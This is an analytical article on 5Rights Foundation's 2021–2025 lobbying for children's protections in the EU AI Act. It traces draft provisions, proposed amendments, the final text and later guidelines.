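# 5Rights Foundation's campaign for children's protections in the EU AI Act

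## 5Rights and the children's clauses in the first draft of the AI Act

5Rights Foundation is a UK-based charity that campaigns for children's rights in the digital world. From 2021 it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which the European Commission proposed in April of that year and the EU adopted in 2024. Above all, 5Rights wanted companies to assess the risks of any AI system likely to interact with or impact on children before releasing it, even if they had not built it for children. 5Rights defines a child as anyone under 18, following the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, the 1989 treaty on which it bases most of its arguments.

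### The organisation

Beeban Kidron, a film director who now sits in the House of Lords without party affiliation, started 5Rights as a campaign in 2012 after investigating how technology affects children. The campaign became a foundation in 2018, and the Charity Commission's *Governance 5RIGHTS FOUNDATION* page lists its registration date as 31 May.

The name refers to five rights, which have changed over time. An older version of 5Rights Foundation's *Our Story* lists the rights to remove, to know, to safety and support, to informed and conscious use, and to digital literacy. The current *Our story* lists privacy, safety, development, agency and participation. The older rights mostly concern what a child can do as a user of online services. The newer ones can also apply to a child affected by a system that he or she never sees, which matters a good deal for AI. On the current page, 5Rights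 also states that it has never taken money from technology companies and never will.

Kidron chaired the charity until 2025. On 20 June of that year 5Rights Foundation (2025) announced that Sir Peter Wanless would replace her and that she would become honorary president. Wanless had been a trustee since 2018 and had run the NSPCC, a large British child-protection charity, for 11 years. Both still held those positions in late 2026, although some online biographies, including ITU's *Baroness Beeban Kidron*, give Kidron's old title. The executive director is Leanda Barrington-Leach, who came to 5Rights from the EU's diplomatic service and had earlier worked in EU advocacy, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Leanda Barrington-Leach*. Although 5Rights began in Britain, it also has an EU president, Mie Oehlenschlæger, and a head of EU affairs.

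### Likely use and intended audience

5Rights brought the idea of age-appropriate design to Brussels after it had become law in Britain. The idea is to build a digital service to suit the ages of the children who will in practice use it. In 2018 Kidron introduced the legislation behind the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, also known as the Children's code. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Explanatory memorandum to the Age Appropriate Design Code 2020* (2020), section 123(1) of the Data Protection Act 2018 required the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, to write a code for online services "likely to be accessed by children".

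The result was a set of 15 standards. The *Age appropriate design code*, published by the regulator's office, the ICO, explains how existing data protection rules apply when the user is a child, and states that it is not a new law. The ICO's *Introduction to the Age appropriate design code* advises companies to map the personal data they collect from children in the UK, check the ages of their visitors, switch off location tracking, set privacy high by default, and stop using nudges that encourage children to hand over more data.

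The code was unusual because it gives a company duties if children are likely to use its service, even if the company never aimed the service at them. Search engines, social media, games and news sites can all be covered. The law firm Reed Smith contrasted this with COPPA, the US children's privacy law, which is mainly concerned with services directed at children. The reasoning is that a company can simply declare that its service is meant for adults, but a regulator can investigate who actually uses it.

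The ICO has said that the code does not cover every service a child could theoretically reach, and its guidance refers to a "significant number" of children without giving a figure. The code also applies only to personal data and, broadly, to commercial online services. It does not cover schools or most online services run by public authorities. A government algorithm that decides whether a family gets child benefit would not normally come under the code, however much the decision matters to the child.

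*General comment No. 25* (2021), by the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, goes further on this point. UN treaty bodies publish general comments as authoritative guides to the treaties they oversee, according to the children's rights network Eurochild. This one, dated 2 March 2021, sets out how the Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to the digital environment, including artificial intelligence and automated systems. It drew on a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries. The Committee asks states to make the best interests of every child a primary consideration in the design and management of digital technology, and to require businesses to carry out and publish child rights impact assessments (checks on how a product may affect children's rights). The duties it describes apply to businesses that "target children, have children as end users or otherwise affect children".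 The last phrase covers algorithms used in benefit decisions as well as social media apps.

A general comment is addressed to governments and cannot bind a software company until a legislature turns it into law. By its own account, 5Rights supported the Committee through three years of drafting General Comment 25 and chaired the steering committee. Digital Watch's *5Rights welcomes adoption of General Comment 25 by UNCRC* also records its support. A few weeks later, the Commission cited the general comment in its draft AI Act.

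5Rights overstated the general comment's role at the time. Its first reaction to the draft, *AI systems that put children at risk to be banned*, presented the AI Act as a response to the general comment. The Commission's own account traces the Act to a political commitment by its president, Ursula von der Leyen, followed by a white paper in February 2020 and a public consultation that drew 1,215 contributions. The general comment was a useful source for one recital, but the law would have come without it.

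### How the draft sorted AI systems

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) based its rules for AI on risk. Most systems would face no new duties, and the strictest requirements would apply to a limited list of systems. The table shows the four risk levels in the April 2021 draft, with the passages on children under each.

| Level | What it covered | What followed | Passages on children |
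|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful subliminal manipulation, exploiting vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, most live biometric identification by police in public places | A ban | Article 5(1)(b) |
| High-risk systems | AI in certain regulated products, such as some toys and medical devices; listed uses in areas such as education, hiring, welfare and policing | Entry to the market only after a conformity assessment, plus duties on risk management, data, documentation and human oversight | Recital 28, Article 9(8) |
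| Transparency duties | Chatbots, emotion recognition, deepfakes | Disclosure that AI is involved | None |
| Everything else | All other AI systems | Voluntary codes of conduct | None |

A conformity assessment checks whether a system meets the law's requirements before it goes on the market. For most of the listed uses, the provider would do this check itself. The Commission justified this by arguing that the sector was young and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. 5Rights' first reaction described high-risk systems as needing "prior approval", which suggests that an official would sign them off, but the draft did not require this for exam-marking systems, for example.

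The more serious difficulty for 5Rights was that the Commission classified systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, as product safety law traditionally does. This was nearly the opposite of the idea behind the Age Appropriate Design Code. Video ranking did not fall within the eight areas on the Commission's list, so an algorithm that ranked videos for 13-year-olds would not have counted as high-risk, however many of them watched. The Commission gave itself the power to add uses to the list later, and Article 7 required it to consider whether the people affected were vulnerable, including because of their age. But it could add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering video ranking would have required changing the law itself.

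Such a change was possible because a Commission proposal can be amended before it becomes law. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* explains that the Commission sends its text to the European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and to the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. Each may amend the text in up to three readings. The Council often agrees on a "general approach" early on, so that Parliament knows roughly where the governments stand. Negotiators from the two institutions then meet with the Commission in closed talks, known as trilogues, to work out a compromise. The proposal becomes law only if Parliament and the Council both formally approve the same text.

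This gives a campaigning group several chances to add wording to the draft. It also means that existing wording can be removed, possibly in a meeting closed to outsiders.

### What the draft said about children

Recital 28 was the most general of the three passages. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give its reasons. They help courts and regulators interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves. The Commission noted in Recital 28 that children have specific rights under Article 24 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and under the Convention, "further elaborated" in General comment No. 25. It said these rights require attention to children's vulnerabilities and the protection and care necessary for their well-being. Because the recital concerned how much harm to fundamental rights should count in deciding whether a system is high-risk, it made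 children's rights a stated reason for regulating a system more strictly. Apart from the mention of age in Article 7, however, the classification rules barely reflected this.

Article 5(1)(b) had more force. It prohibited AI systems that exploit "the vulnerabilities of a specific group of persons due to their age" or disability to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Unlike the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the article did not mention children by name, and 5Rights wanted it to.

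In its April post, 5Rights suggested that this ban could apply to persuasive design, meaning features such as reward loops that companies build into their products to hold attention and form habits. It had been writing about these features for years and linked them to anxiety, lost sleep and damage to children's education. This reading of the ban is possible but optimistic. An authority would have had to show that the feature exploited a weakness specific to the child's age, that it materially distorted the child's behaviour, and that harm resulted or was likely. The words "in order to" also seem to require some evidence of purpose. A company could answer that its feed holds the attention of 40-year-olds in the same way, and that nobody had set out to exploit children.

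5Rights' more basic worry was that the bans could not be enforced. 5Rights Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the feedback it sent to the Commission that August, welcomed the prohibitions on subliminal manipulation and on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, but objected that there was "no means to enforce these provisions in the current text". Taken literally, this goes too far, because the draft provided for penalties and required national market surveillance authorities, the regulators who would enforce the Act, to monitor whether companies met their obligations. The complaint makes better sense as 5Rights put it four months later. 5Rights Foundation's *Children's Rights and AI Oversight* (2021) argued that the ban could not work unless the regulator had a clear duty to investigate algorithms on behalf of children and an agreed standard for judging them.

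Under the draft, the provider of a high-risk system would have to keep technical documentation and logs and, for most listed uses, register the system in a public database, which would give inspectors a starting point. A company whose recommendation system might breach Article 5 would file nothing, because it would be unlikely to describe its own product as prohibited. Someone would have to suspect a problem and then examine the system, and the draft did not require anyone to do so on children's behalf.

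Article 9(8) was the passage closest to 5Rights' own thinking. Article 9 required providers of high-risk systems, for as long as the system was in use, to identify foreseeable risks and to eliminate or reduce them as far as possible through design. Paragraph 8 required them to consider specifically whether the system was "likely to be accessed by or have an impact on children". "Likely to be accessed by" matches the test in the UK code, and "have an impact on" serves the same purpose as "otherwise affect children" in the general comment. 5Rights praised the wording warmly in its August feedback, arguing that few technologies are intended for children.

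Two cases that 5Rights cited in April show what the phrase could cover. In the Netherlands, an automated system led to 26,000 families wrongly losing child benefits, and children from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. In the UK, an algorithm for grading exams discriminated against children from poorer backgrounds. The Dutch children did not use the system, so a test based on access alone would have missed them. Both kinds of system fell within the Commission's high-risk areas, and under Article 9(8) a provider would have had to consider children before putting either into service. It was less clear what the provider then had to do, since "specific consideration" is a soft requirement.

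The paragraph also applied its likely-use test only to systems that already qualified as high-risk by their intended purpose, so the test could adjust their providers' duties but not bring other systems under the strict rules. Article 9 therefore did not cover automated friend recommendations, one of the dangers 5Rights listed in December 2021. 5Rights found them on 75% of the most popular social networking sites and warned that they had enabled predators to contact children.

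In its August feedback, 5Rights described Recital 28, the Article 5 prohibitions and Article 9 together as "ground-breaking" and said keeping them in the final law would be critical. It also wanted the likely-use test applied throughout the Regulation, including when deciding which systems were high-risk.

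## What 5Rights asked for, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, 5Rights told the Commission in general terms what it wanted from the AI Act. By December it had drafted legal wording, article by article, that a member of the European Parliament (MEP) could copy into an amendment, and one MEP later did so almost word for word.

In its August feedback, 5Rights Foundation also asked for instructions that children could understand, supervised trials of new AI systems that took account of children's needs, and monitoring data that included users' ages or age ranges. The December amendments left out these smaller requests.

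### The December 2021 amendments

The simplest amendment defined a child in Article 3 as any person under 18. The draft mentioned children without giving an age. EU data protection law lets a 16-year-old consent to an online service's use of personal data, and countries may lower that age to 13. Without a definition, a company could have argued that protections for children ended in the mid-teens.

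5Rights also wanted the Article 5 ban to name children and cover systems exploiting the vulnerabilities "of children or a specific group of persons". The legal gain would have been modest, because children already form a group defined by age. 5Rights did not propose removing the words "in order to", so the difficulty of showing a company's purpose would have remained.

The main demand was a new rule in Article 6(2) giving high-risk status to every AI system "likely to interact with or impact on children". 5Rights' reasons, given in August, were that children may not realise they are dealing with an AI system, are less able to cope with harm or seek redress, and can suffer more severe and longer-lasting effects. 5Rights also worried that the Commission's scheme, which relied on secondary legislation, would leave loopholes.

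In the body of the December paper, 5Rights presents automatic high-risk status as a fallback. It would have preferred a risk assessment before release, with special attention to children, to decide which systems were high-risk. But it drafted wording for legislators only for the fallback, which was the broader of the two ideas.

The next three demands concerned enforcement, and 5Rights proposed adding all of them to Article 65, on AI systems that present a risk. Under the first, the precautionary principle would apply to any system likely to interact with or impact on children. 5Rights took its definition of the principle from a UNESCO ethics commission, which said people should act to avoid or reduce morally unacceptable harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain". A regulator could then step in before anyone had proved that a feature damaged children. The amendment did not specify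 how plausible the harm had to be, or what the regulator should do about it.

The second would have shifted the burden of proof to the operator. Once an authority had sufficient reason to think that a system exploited children's vulnerabilities or violated their rights, "intentionally or unintentionally", the operator would have to show that it complied with the law. 5Rights argued that children cannot be expected to understand or challenge automated decisions, and that many do not know an algorithm could have suggested a new "friend" to them. It later described the change as taking the burden off the child victim. In a case under Article 65, however, the authority would normally have to prove the breach, so the change would mainly have helped regulators, which is still a real benefit because the company holds most of the evidence.

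The third amendment gave the authority a duty to investigate "the design goals, data inputs, model selection, implementation and outcomes" of a suspect system, following the four-step model that 5Rights published in the same paper. Operators would have to give the authority access to staff, internal communications, code and data samples, and allow tests on the platform itself. 5Rights wrote that it expected regulators to actively analyse systems that affect children, but under its amendment the duty began only when there was already "sufficient reason" for suspicion. The Commission's draft already required an evaluation when an authority had sufficient reason to think a system presented a risk. 5Rights added a description of what the authority must examine and a right to see it.

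Finally, 5Rights wanted the European Artificial Intelligence Board, the proposed body of national regulators, to issue statutory guidance on children's rights and minimum standards for evaluating automated systems. It also wanted to require the Commission to adopt specifications on how providers should take children into account when managing risk, which would have helped define the "specific consideration" that Article 9(8) required.

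### When a system is likely to reach children

5Rights explained in a footnote that "likely" meant it had to be "more probable than not" that a system would interact with or impact on children. The assessment would depend on whether the system's content and design were likely to appeal to children, and on any measures that restricted or discouraged their access.

The footnote does not specify what has to be more probable than not. Any app with a million users passes if the test is whether at least one child will use it, but very few would pass if the test is whether a given user is a child. 5Rights later estimated that one in three users of digital products and services is under 18, which puts the chance for an average user well below half. The sensible reading lies somewhere between the two, perhaps close to the "significant number" of children in the UK regulator's guidance. The footnote's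 criteria also don't help with systems that affect children who never use them, such as a benefits algorithm, which has no content that could appeal to a child.

*Children's rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a 5Rights Foundation letter that seven other organisations also signed, includes a looser alternative from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's recommendation on children in the digital environment applies to services if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that children will access or use them. Children's use can be foreseeable even when it is unlikely, so this test would cover more services, such as a photo editor aimed at professionals that some teenagers will inevitably try. It is narrower in another way because it mentions only access and use, so lawmakers who copied it unchanged would have left out the children in the Dutch benefits case.

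The signatories stressed that "more probable than not" did not require age assurance (verifying or estimating users' ages) or monitoring of users. This is correct, because one can judge a product's appeal, its barriers to entry and what a company can reasonably foresee by examining the product, without learning users' ages. But barriers to entry count in the company's favour under 5Rights' test, so a company that wanted to avoid the duties would still have a reason to introduce age checks.

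### How much software would be high-risk?

The strongest objection to the Article 6(2) amendment is that it would have made most consumer software high-risk. If a third of users are children, as 5Rights' own figures indicate, few providers of popular products could claim that children were unlikely to use them. The Commission's definition of AI was also very wide. Annex I of the draft included statistical approaches and "search and optimization methods" as well as machine learning (reproduced among proposed amendments on the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack, 2022). A spell-checker, a spam filter or the computer opponent in a football game could have qualified. Each provider would then have needed a conformity assessment, technical documentation, logs and human oversight.

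This conflicted with the structure of the whole law. The Commission wrote in recital 27 of its draft that high-risk status "should be limited to those that have a significant harmful impact" on health, safety and fundamental rights. Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two MEPs in charge of the proposal, endorsed the risk-based approach in the European Parliament's draft report of April 2022 and added that regulation should support innovation and business rather than hinder them.

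There are also disadvantages for children. Regulators who must supervise thousands of harmless systems have less time for the dangerous ones, and a small developer might find it cheaper to exclude under-18s than to comply.

In December 2021, 5Rights responded by asserting that the argument about stifling innovation "is simply untrue". The better argument, in the 2022 letter, is that the risk to children of interacting with AI is "distinct from and higher than" the risk for adults, so a product that seems harmless to its designers may not be harmless to a ten-year-old. That is a good reason to check products with children in mind, but it does not justify presuming that all of them are dangerous before anyone has checked.

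### The lighter version of May 2022

In their letter of 9 May 2022 to MEPs and the Council, the signatories came close to conceding this. They asked for a child rights impact assessment of every AI system likely to interact with or impact on children, followed by measures to reduce the risks "if necessary". They added that the process could be limited to risks to children and need not include the general risk management that the draft prescribed for high-risk systems.

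The letter came from a coalition of eight groups: 5Rights, Eurochild, Missing Children Europe, Terre des Hommes, the European Parents' Association, Mental Health Europe, ECPAT International (which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children), and a European research network on problematic internet use. They claimed to represent more than 2,000 children's rights organisations, as well as parents' and mental health associations, and to speak for some 200 million people. That is nearly half the EU's population, so the figure presumably includes everyone whose interests the groups believe they defend.

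This version answers much of the objection, because the developer of a spell-checker could briefly record that it had found no particular risk to children and do nothing more. But it would cover just as many systems. Every developer of a popular app would still have to do the exercise, and the coalition proposed no exemption for small firms or trivial functions. A short list of exempt uses would have dealt with most of these cases.

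The coalition did not say who would check the assessments, or whether companies would have to publish them or send them to a regulator. It also offered no legal wording. A company that earns its money from a recommendation feed has an interest in finding the risks acceptable. The letter's second request, for regulators to have a proactive duty to investigate on behalf of children, would have helped, because even a social media company whose feed was not on the high-risk list would have had an assessment on file for an investigator to test. This version balanced the number of children protected against the burden on companies better than the others 5Rights put forward between 2021 and 2023, although it needed much more drafting.

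### The amendments in Parliament

MEPs on the two lead committees, for the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE), tabled their amendments in June 2022, some 3,000 according to the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Hilde Vautmans, a Belgian liberal, put forward much of the December paper in *4 Amendments of Hilde VAUTMANS related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Her amendment 2710 applied the precautionary principle, and 2712 contained the duty to investigate, the reversed burden of proof and the right of access to code and staff. The copying was close enough that both texts have the same typing error, in a phrase about reason "to consider that that an AI system" exploits children.

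Her other two amendments were less literal. Amendment 862 classed systems likely to reach or affect children as high-risk "for this group", and Amendment 1747 required such systems to have a risk management process covering "content, contact, conduct and contract risks". Roughly, these are the risks in what children see, whom they meet, how they behave and what companies sell them. Together, the two amendments could have supported a separate set of duties for children, along the lines of the May letter, though the term "high-risk" would have needed some clarification.

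Parltrack's list of amendments for Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese socialist, includes 1114, which defined a child as anyone below 18, and 1176, which rewrote the ban to cover systems that exploit, or "may be reasonably foreseen to exploit", the vulnerabilities of children. Amendment 1176 also added economic harm and replaced "in order to" with "with the effect or likely effect of", so an authority would no longer have to show what a company intended. The amendment's wording was clearly better for children than 5Rights' own, and 5Rights adopted it.

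The endorsement came on 7 March 2023, in 5Rights Foundation's *Children's rights in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a letter from the same eight organisations to the two committees. They matched each demand to amendments already on the table:

- 1176 for the ban
- 2710 and 2711 for the precautionary principle
- 2712 and 2713 for the burden of proof
- 1454 for high-risk status
- 208 and 2548 for guidance from the AI Board

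They also asked MEPs not to weaken anything in the Commission's draft, including Article 9(8).

### Narrower demands in 2023

By then the main demand had changed again. The March letter asked for high-risk status only for systems "likely to impact on children's safety or personal development". It no longer asked for a separate impact assessment, even though Vautmans's amendment 1747 offered a way to introduce something like it. The table compares the versions, using a general-audience video feed popular with teenagers as a test case.

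| Date | Systems covered | Duty on the provider | Would it cover the video feed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August and December 2021 | All those likely to reach or affect children | Full high-risk rules | Yes |
| May 2022 | All those likely to interact with or impact on children | Child rights impact assessment, with mitigation if necessary | Yes |
| March 2023 | Those likely to impact on children's safety or personal development | Full high-risk rules | If such an impact is likely |
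| June 2023 | Those intended to shape children's education or cognitive and emotional development | Full high-risk rules | No |

In 2022 the coalition had kept the wide scope but lightened the duty. In March 2023 it restored the heavier duty but narrowed the scope. The narrower scope reasonably leaves out spell-checkers, which are unlikely to affect a child's safety. But companies would have had to judge their products' likely impact to know whether the law required them to assess it, and many would have judged it small.

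The coalition appealed again on 12 April, calling for "strict due diligence procedures" for systems that pose risks to children, according to Agence Europe's *Ahead of Parliament's committee vote, NGO coalition calls on MEPs to strengthen*. The committees voted on 11 May, and the result dismayed 5Rights. In *European Parliament's revisions of AI Act risk jeopardising child safety*, it complained that MEPs had replaced a ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities with a more general one, set the threshold for harm "so high as to be meaningless", and failed to keep systems affecting children's safety or development on the high-risk list. It argued that these changes made any duty to consider children "practically inexistent".

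This criticism is partly unfair, because the Commission's article had never named children either. The complaint about the high-risk list is better founded. In amendment 289 of their April 2022 draft, Benifei and Tudorache had added to the list systems "intended to be used by children" in ways that significantly affect their personal development, including through personalised education. They described the draft as containing points on which they "could easily agree", but the addition was gone a year later.

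The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, in amendments that the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal. The text required significant harm before the ban applied, which supports 5Rights' objection to the threshold. But the ban covered systems that distort behaviour in effect as well as by design, so it kept the most useful idea in amendment 1176 and left out only the reference to children. Parliament also put the recommendation systems of very large social media platforms on the high-risk list, which would have brought the biggest video feeds under strict rules for users of every age. 5Rights' criticism of the committees does not mention this listing.

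Trilogues began the same day. Eurochild's *AI Act trilogues*, a statement by the eight organisations, narrowed the campaign to two requests. It asked negotiators to make clear that the ban protects children specifically, with a harm threshold and burden of proof that take their needs into account. It also asked them to list as high-risk any system "intended to be used to shape" children's education or their cognitive and emotional development. The request about the burden of proof suggests that Parliament had not kept the reversal in amendment 2712.

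The word "intended" was a large concession, because in May 2022 the same coalition had warned that limiting protection to systems intended for children would exclude the "vast majority" of those they use. Under the June wording, a maths tutor designed for ten-year-olds would be high-risk, but a general-purpose chatbot the same children used for homework would probably not be. The June request is close to amendment 289, and the coalition may have judged that negotiators would accept only something close to wording they had already seen. If so, after two years of campaigning it was asking for roughly what Parliament's own negotiators had proposed in April 2022.

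## What the AI Act says about children, and what has changed since 2024

The EU institutions reached a deal on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the law, Regulation 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August. The final text kept most of the passages on children from the Commission's first draft, though it weakened some of them, and included very little of what 5Rights had tried to add.

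### Draft, demand and law

| Subject | April 2021 draft | What 5Rights wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban: intent | "In order to" distort behaviour | From March 2023, effect to be enough | "With the objective, or the effect" |
| Ban: harm | Physical or psychological | From March 2023, economic harm too | Any "significant harm" |
| Ban: children named | No, only age | Yes | No, only age |
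| Article 9 duty | "Specific consideration" of likely access by or impact on children | Keep it and extend it | "Consideration" of likely adverse impact on under-18s, given the system's purpose |
| Education (Annex III) | Admission and assessment | In June 2023, all systems meant to shape children's education or development | Also choosing a pupil's level of education and detecting cheating |
| General comment No. 25 | Recital 28 | Keep it | Recital 48, and a mention in recital 9 |
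| Transparency | Tell people they are dealing with AI | Information children can understand | Same duty, with age mentioned in recital 132 |
| High-risk status for systems likely to reach children | No | Yes | No |
| Child rights impact assessment | No | Yes, in May 2022 | No |
| Precautionary principle, reversed burden of proof | No | Yes | No |

The ban improved most. It now covers effect as well as intent, and recital 29 allows for harm that builds up over time, as harm from habit-forming products can. But the harm must now be "significant". *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, asks whether a violation of children's rights would be enough, and the ban's wording does not settle this.

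The ban still does not name children. Leiden Law Blog's *The draft AI Act and children* pointed out that "age" in the draft could include older people or leave out some children. A court is unlikely to decide that a ten-year-old's age does not make them vulnerable, but a company might argue this about a 17-year-old.

For 5Rights, the final version of Article 9 is worse than the draft. The draft required companies to consider whether children were likely to use a system or be affected by it. Under the final version, in paragraph 9 of the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s "in view of its intended purpose". If a company sold software for assessing adult trainees and schools started using it, the draft would have required the company to consider the pupils once their use became likely. Under the final version, the company can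 answer that it designed the product for adults, although Article 9 still requires it to evaluate foreseeable misuse. Negotiators also deleted the word "specific", which weakened an already soft requirement. In return, 5Rights got an explicit age of 18 in a binding article, though not the general definition it wanted in Article 3.

Some of the failed demands survive in the Act in weaker form. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. A benefits office would have to do this, so the Act offers some protection against a repeat of the Dutch scandal. But Article 27 does not require a separate assessment of the effects on children, and it does not apply to a social media company's feed. Article 79 requires market surveillance authorities to give "particular attention" to systems that present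 a risk to vulnerable groups, which is a much weaker version of the duty to investigate.

Parliament's plan to put the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms on the high-risk list also failed. The Digital Services Act of 2022 partly fills this gap by requiring very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to children's rights. For the biggest video feeds, this requirement is close to the impact assessment the coalition requested in May 2022.

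### A companion chatbot and a 14-year-old

Companion chatbots are a harder case. A 14-year-old might, for example, talk to an invented friend every evening on an app made for a general audience.

Under 5Rights' December 2021 amendment, the app would have been high-risk if children were likely to use it, and the company would then have had to meet the full set of duties before launch. Cartoon characters and a sign-up form that accepts any date of birth would suggest that children were likely to use it, while a working age check would suggest that they were not.

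The app is not high-risk under the Act, because Annex III does not list companionship as a use. Annex III does list emotion recognition based on biometric data, so a version that read the user's mood from their voice or face would be high-risk. Guessing the user's mood from typed messages would not count as emotion recognition under the Act.

The company must tell users that they are talking to an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Under Recital 132, it should also take account of users' age if it intends the system to interact with children too. Disclosure does little for the 14-year-old, who may know that the friend is software and become attached to it anyway.

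That leaves the Article 5 ban. Suppose the app sends pleading messages whenever the teenager tries to log off, and the teenager stops sleeping properly. An authority could argue that the app exploits a vulnerability due to age and distorts the child's behaviour, whether or not the company intended it to. It would still have to show that the harm was significant or likely to become so, and that the vulnerability came from the user's age and not from loneliness, which many adults share. The case would be much stronger against a chatbot that encouraged self-harm. The Act therefore gives regulators a way to remove the worst companion apps, but it does not require the company to look for dangers before a child is exposed to them.

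Since July 2026, which regulator oversees a chatbot has depended partly on who made its underlying model. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, if the same corporate group built both the chatbot and its general-purpose model, or if the chatbot is part of a very large platform. A start-up that uses another company's model answers to a national authority. The AI Office can order companies to give it access to their systems and explain them, and can inspect their premises. 5Rights wanted powers much like these in 2021, but it also wanted a duty to use them for children, which the AI Office does not have.

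### Verdicts on the Act

After the March vote, 5Rights Foundation published *AI Act has potential to transform children's online experience* (2024), in which Leanda Barrington-Leach called the law "a landmark achievement" but added that "the road ahead remains long". 5Rights praised the ban, the Article 9 duty and the labelling of AI-generated material, and asked for guidelines confirming that vulnerability due to age covers everyone under 18.

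5Rights Foundation's statement is generous to the legislators. It leaves out high-risk status for systems likely to reach children and impact assessments, which had been central to the campaign. It also overstates the duty on providers of high-risk systems, describing them as having to take "special account" of children when the final Act requires less. Ten months earlier, 5Rights had attacked the high harm threshold in the committees' text. The final Act also has a high threshold, so that criticism was still valid, though 5Rights had good reason to be polite about a law whose guidelines it hoped to influence.

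Lawyers outside the campaign were less enthusiastic about the Act. *How the EU Safeguards Children's Rights in the Digital Environment* finds "great promise" for children in the Digital Services Act but considers the AI Act's potential "less clear and certain". Its main complaint, which 5Rights had also made in 2021, is that profiling, connected toys and social media recommendations can affect children every day without counting as high-risk. The chapter proposes binding principles for all AI systems, including the best interests of the child. This would be less demanding than classifying everything children use as high-risk, and probably easier to defend.

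*The AI Act, its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments* (Dreyer, 2025) found only "few and indirect references" to children's rights guarantees. This slightly understates the Act's coverage, since Article 9(9) mentions under-18s directly. Dreyer also saw a useful opening in the requirement that providers of high-risk systems assess risks to fundamental rights, which include children's rights. The report is not entirely independent of the cause, because the German children's charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk commissioned it and later signed a letter with 5Rights.

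Nomisha Kurian, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, was more positive, especially about education. But the claim that the Act treats all educational AI as high-risk is too broad, because Annex III lists only particular uses, such as admissions and evaluating what pupils have learned. A simple vocabulary app may fall outside them. Kurian's criticism of the deepfake rules was more convincing. The Act relied on labelling, which does not help a girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude picture of her, because the picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

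### How much was 5Rights' doing?

Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the Act, later told a conference session that the provisions protecting children "were not initially present" and were added through amendments, according to Digital Watch's *WS #172 Regulating AI and Emerging Risks for Children's Rights*. The quoted words are from Digital Watch's summary of his remarks. His account would support a claim that campaigners had a large influence on the Act, and Kurian credits child rights groups with bringing it a level of attention to children that early drafts lacked.

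The April 2021 draft contradicts this claim, since it already contained the ban on exploiting age, the Article 9 duty, the education uses and the reference to General comment No. 25. Kurian's example of a later addition, recital 28a, is nearly the same as the Commission's original recital 28. Benifei may have been thinking of narrower changes, such as the age of 18, but the claim is wrong as a general account of the Act.

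5Rights can claim some indirect credit for the draft, because it had supported the UN committee that wrote the general comment. Its influence on later changes is harder to establish. The most valuable change, removing intent from the ban, was in the Council's position by December 2022, three months before the coalition endorsed it. The age of 18 matches a 5Rights demand, but every member state has ratified the UN Convention, so negotiators had an obvious reason to choose it anyway. Parliament also secured a ban on systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, which 5Rights had not proposed in its amendments.

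Dreyer, who makes the best case for the campaign, says that legislators had deleted or diluted the references to children and that only the open letter of June 2023 brought the subject back into the trilogues. Dreyer counts more than 2,000 signatories, although only eight organisations signed. Dreyer also reports that during those trilogues negotiators removed several explicit references to children or replaced them with phrases such as "vulnerable groups". The letter may have helped to save Article 9(9), which would be a real achievement, but negotiators did not fully grant either of its two requests. 5Rights probably did more to keep children in the text than to change what the text required.

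### Guidelines and the general-purpose AI code

The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the Commission published the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which discuss age alongside disability and social or economic situation. Their examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges and a game that uses personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The second example supports 5Rights' 2021 argument that the ban could cover persuasive design. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and an authority would still have to prove significant harm in each case.

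Fines became possible in August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that no authority had announced any enforcement under Article 5 by early 2026, a year after the bans began to apply. It also described responsibility for enforcement as highly scattered, with some countries dividing the bans among several authorities.

5Rights had less success with the code of practice for general-purpose AI, the models behind chatbots and many other products. The code is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the Act. In 2025, 5Rights and more than 15 other organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, wrote to Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen about the third draft. 5Rights Foundation's *The EU's Code of Practice for General Purpose AI cannot abandon children* objected that the draft sidelined fundamental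 rights and protections for children, and argued that "not recognising risks means not mitigating them".

The final code, published that July, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None is specific to children. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This may lead them to consider children, but the code leaves much of that to their judgement.

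### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the AI Omnibus, part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. 5Rights had tried to prevent this with its *Joint letter against delays and deregulatory changes in the EU AI Act*, in which it joined more than 45 groups and experts in asking Virkkunen not to weaken protections that legislators had already agreed.

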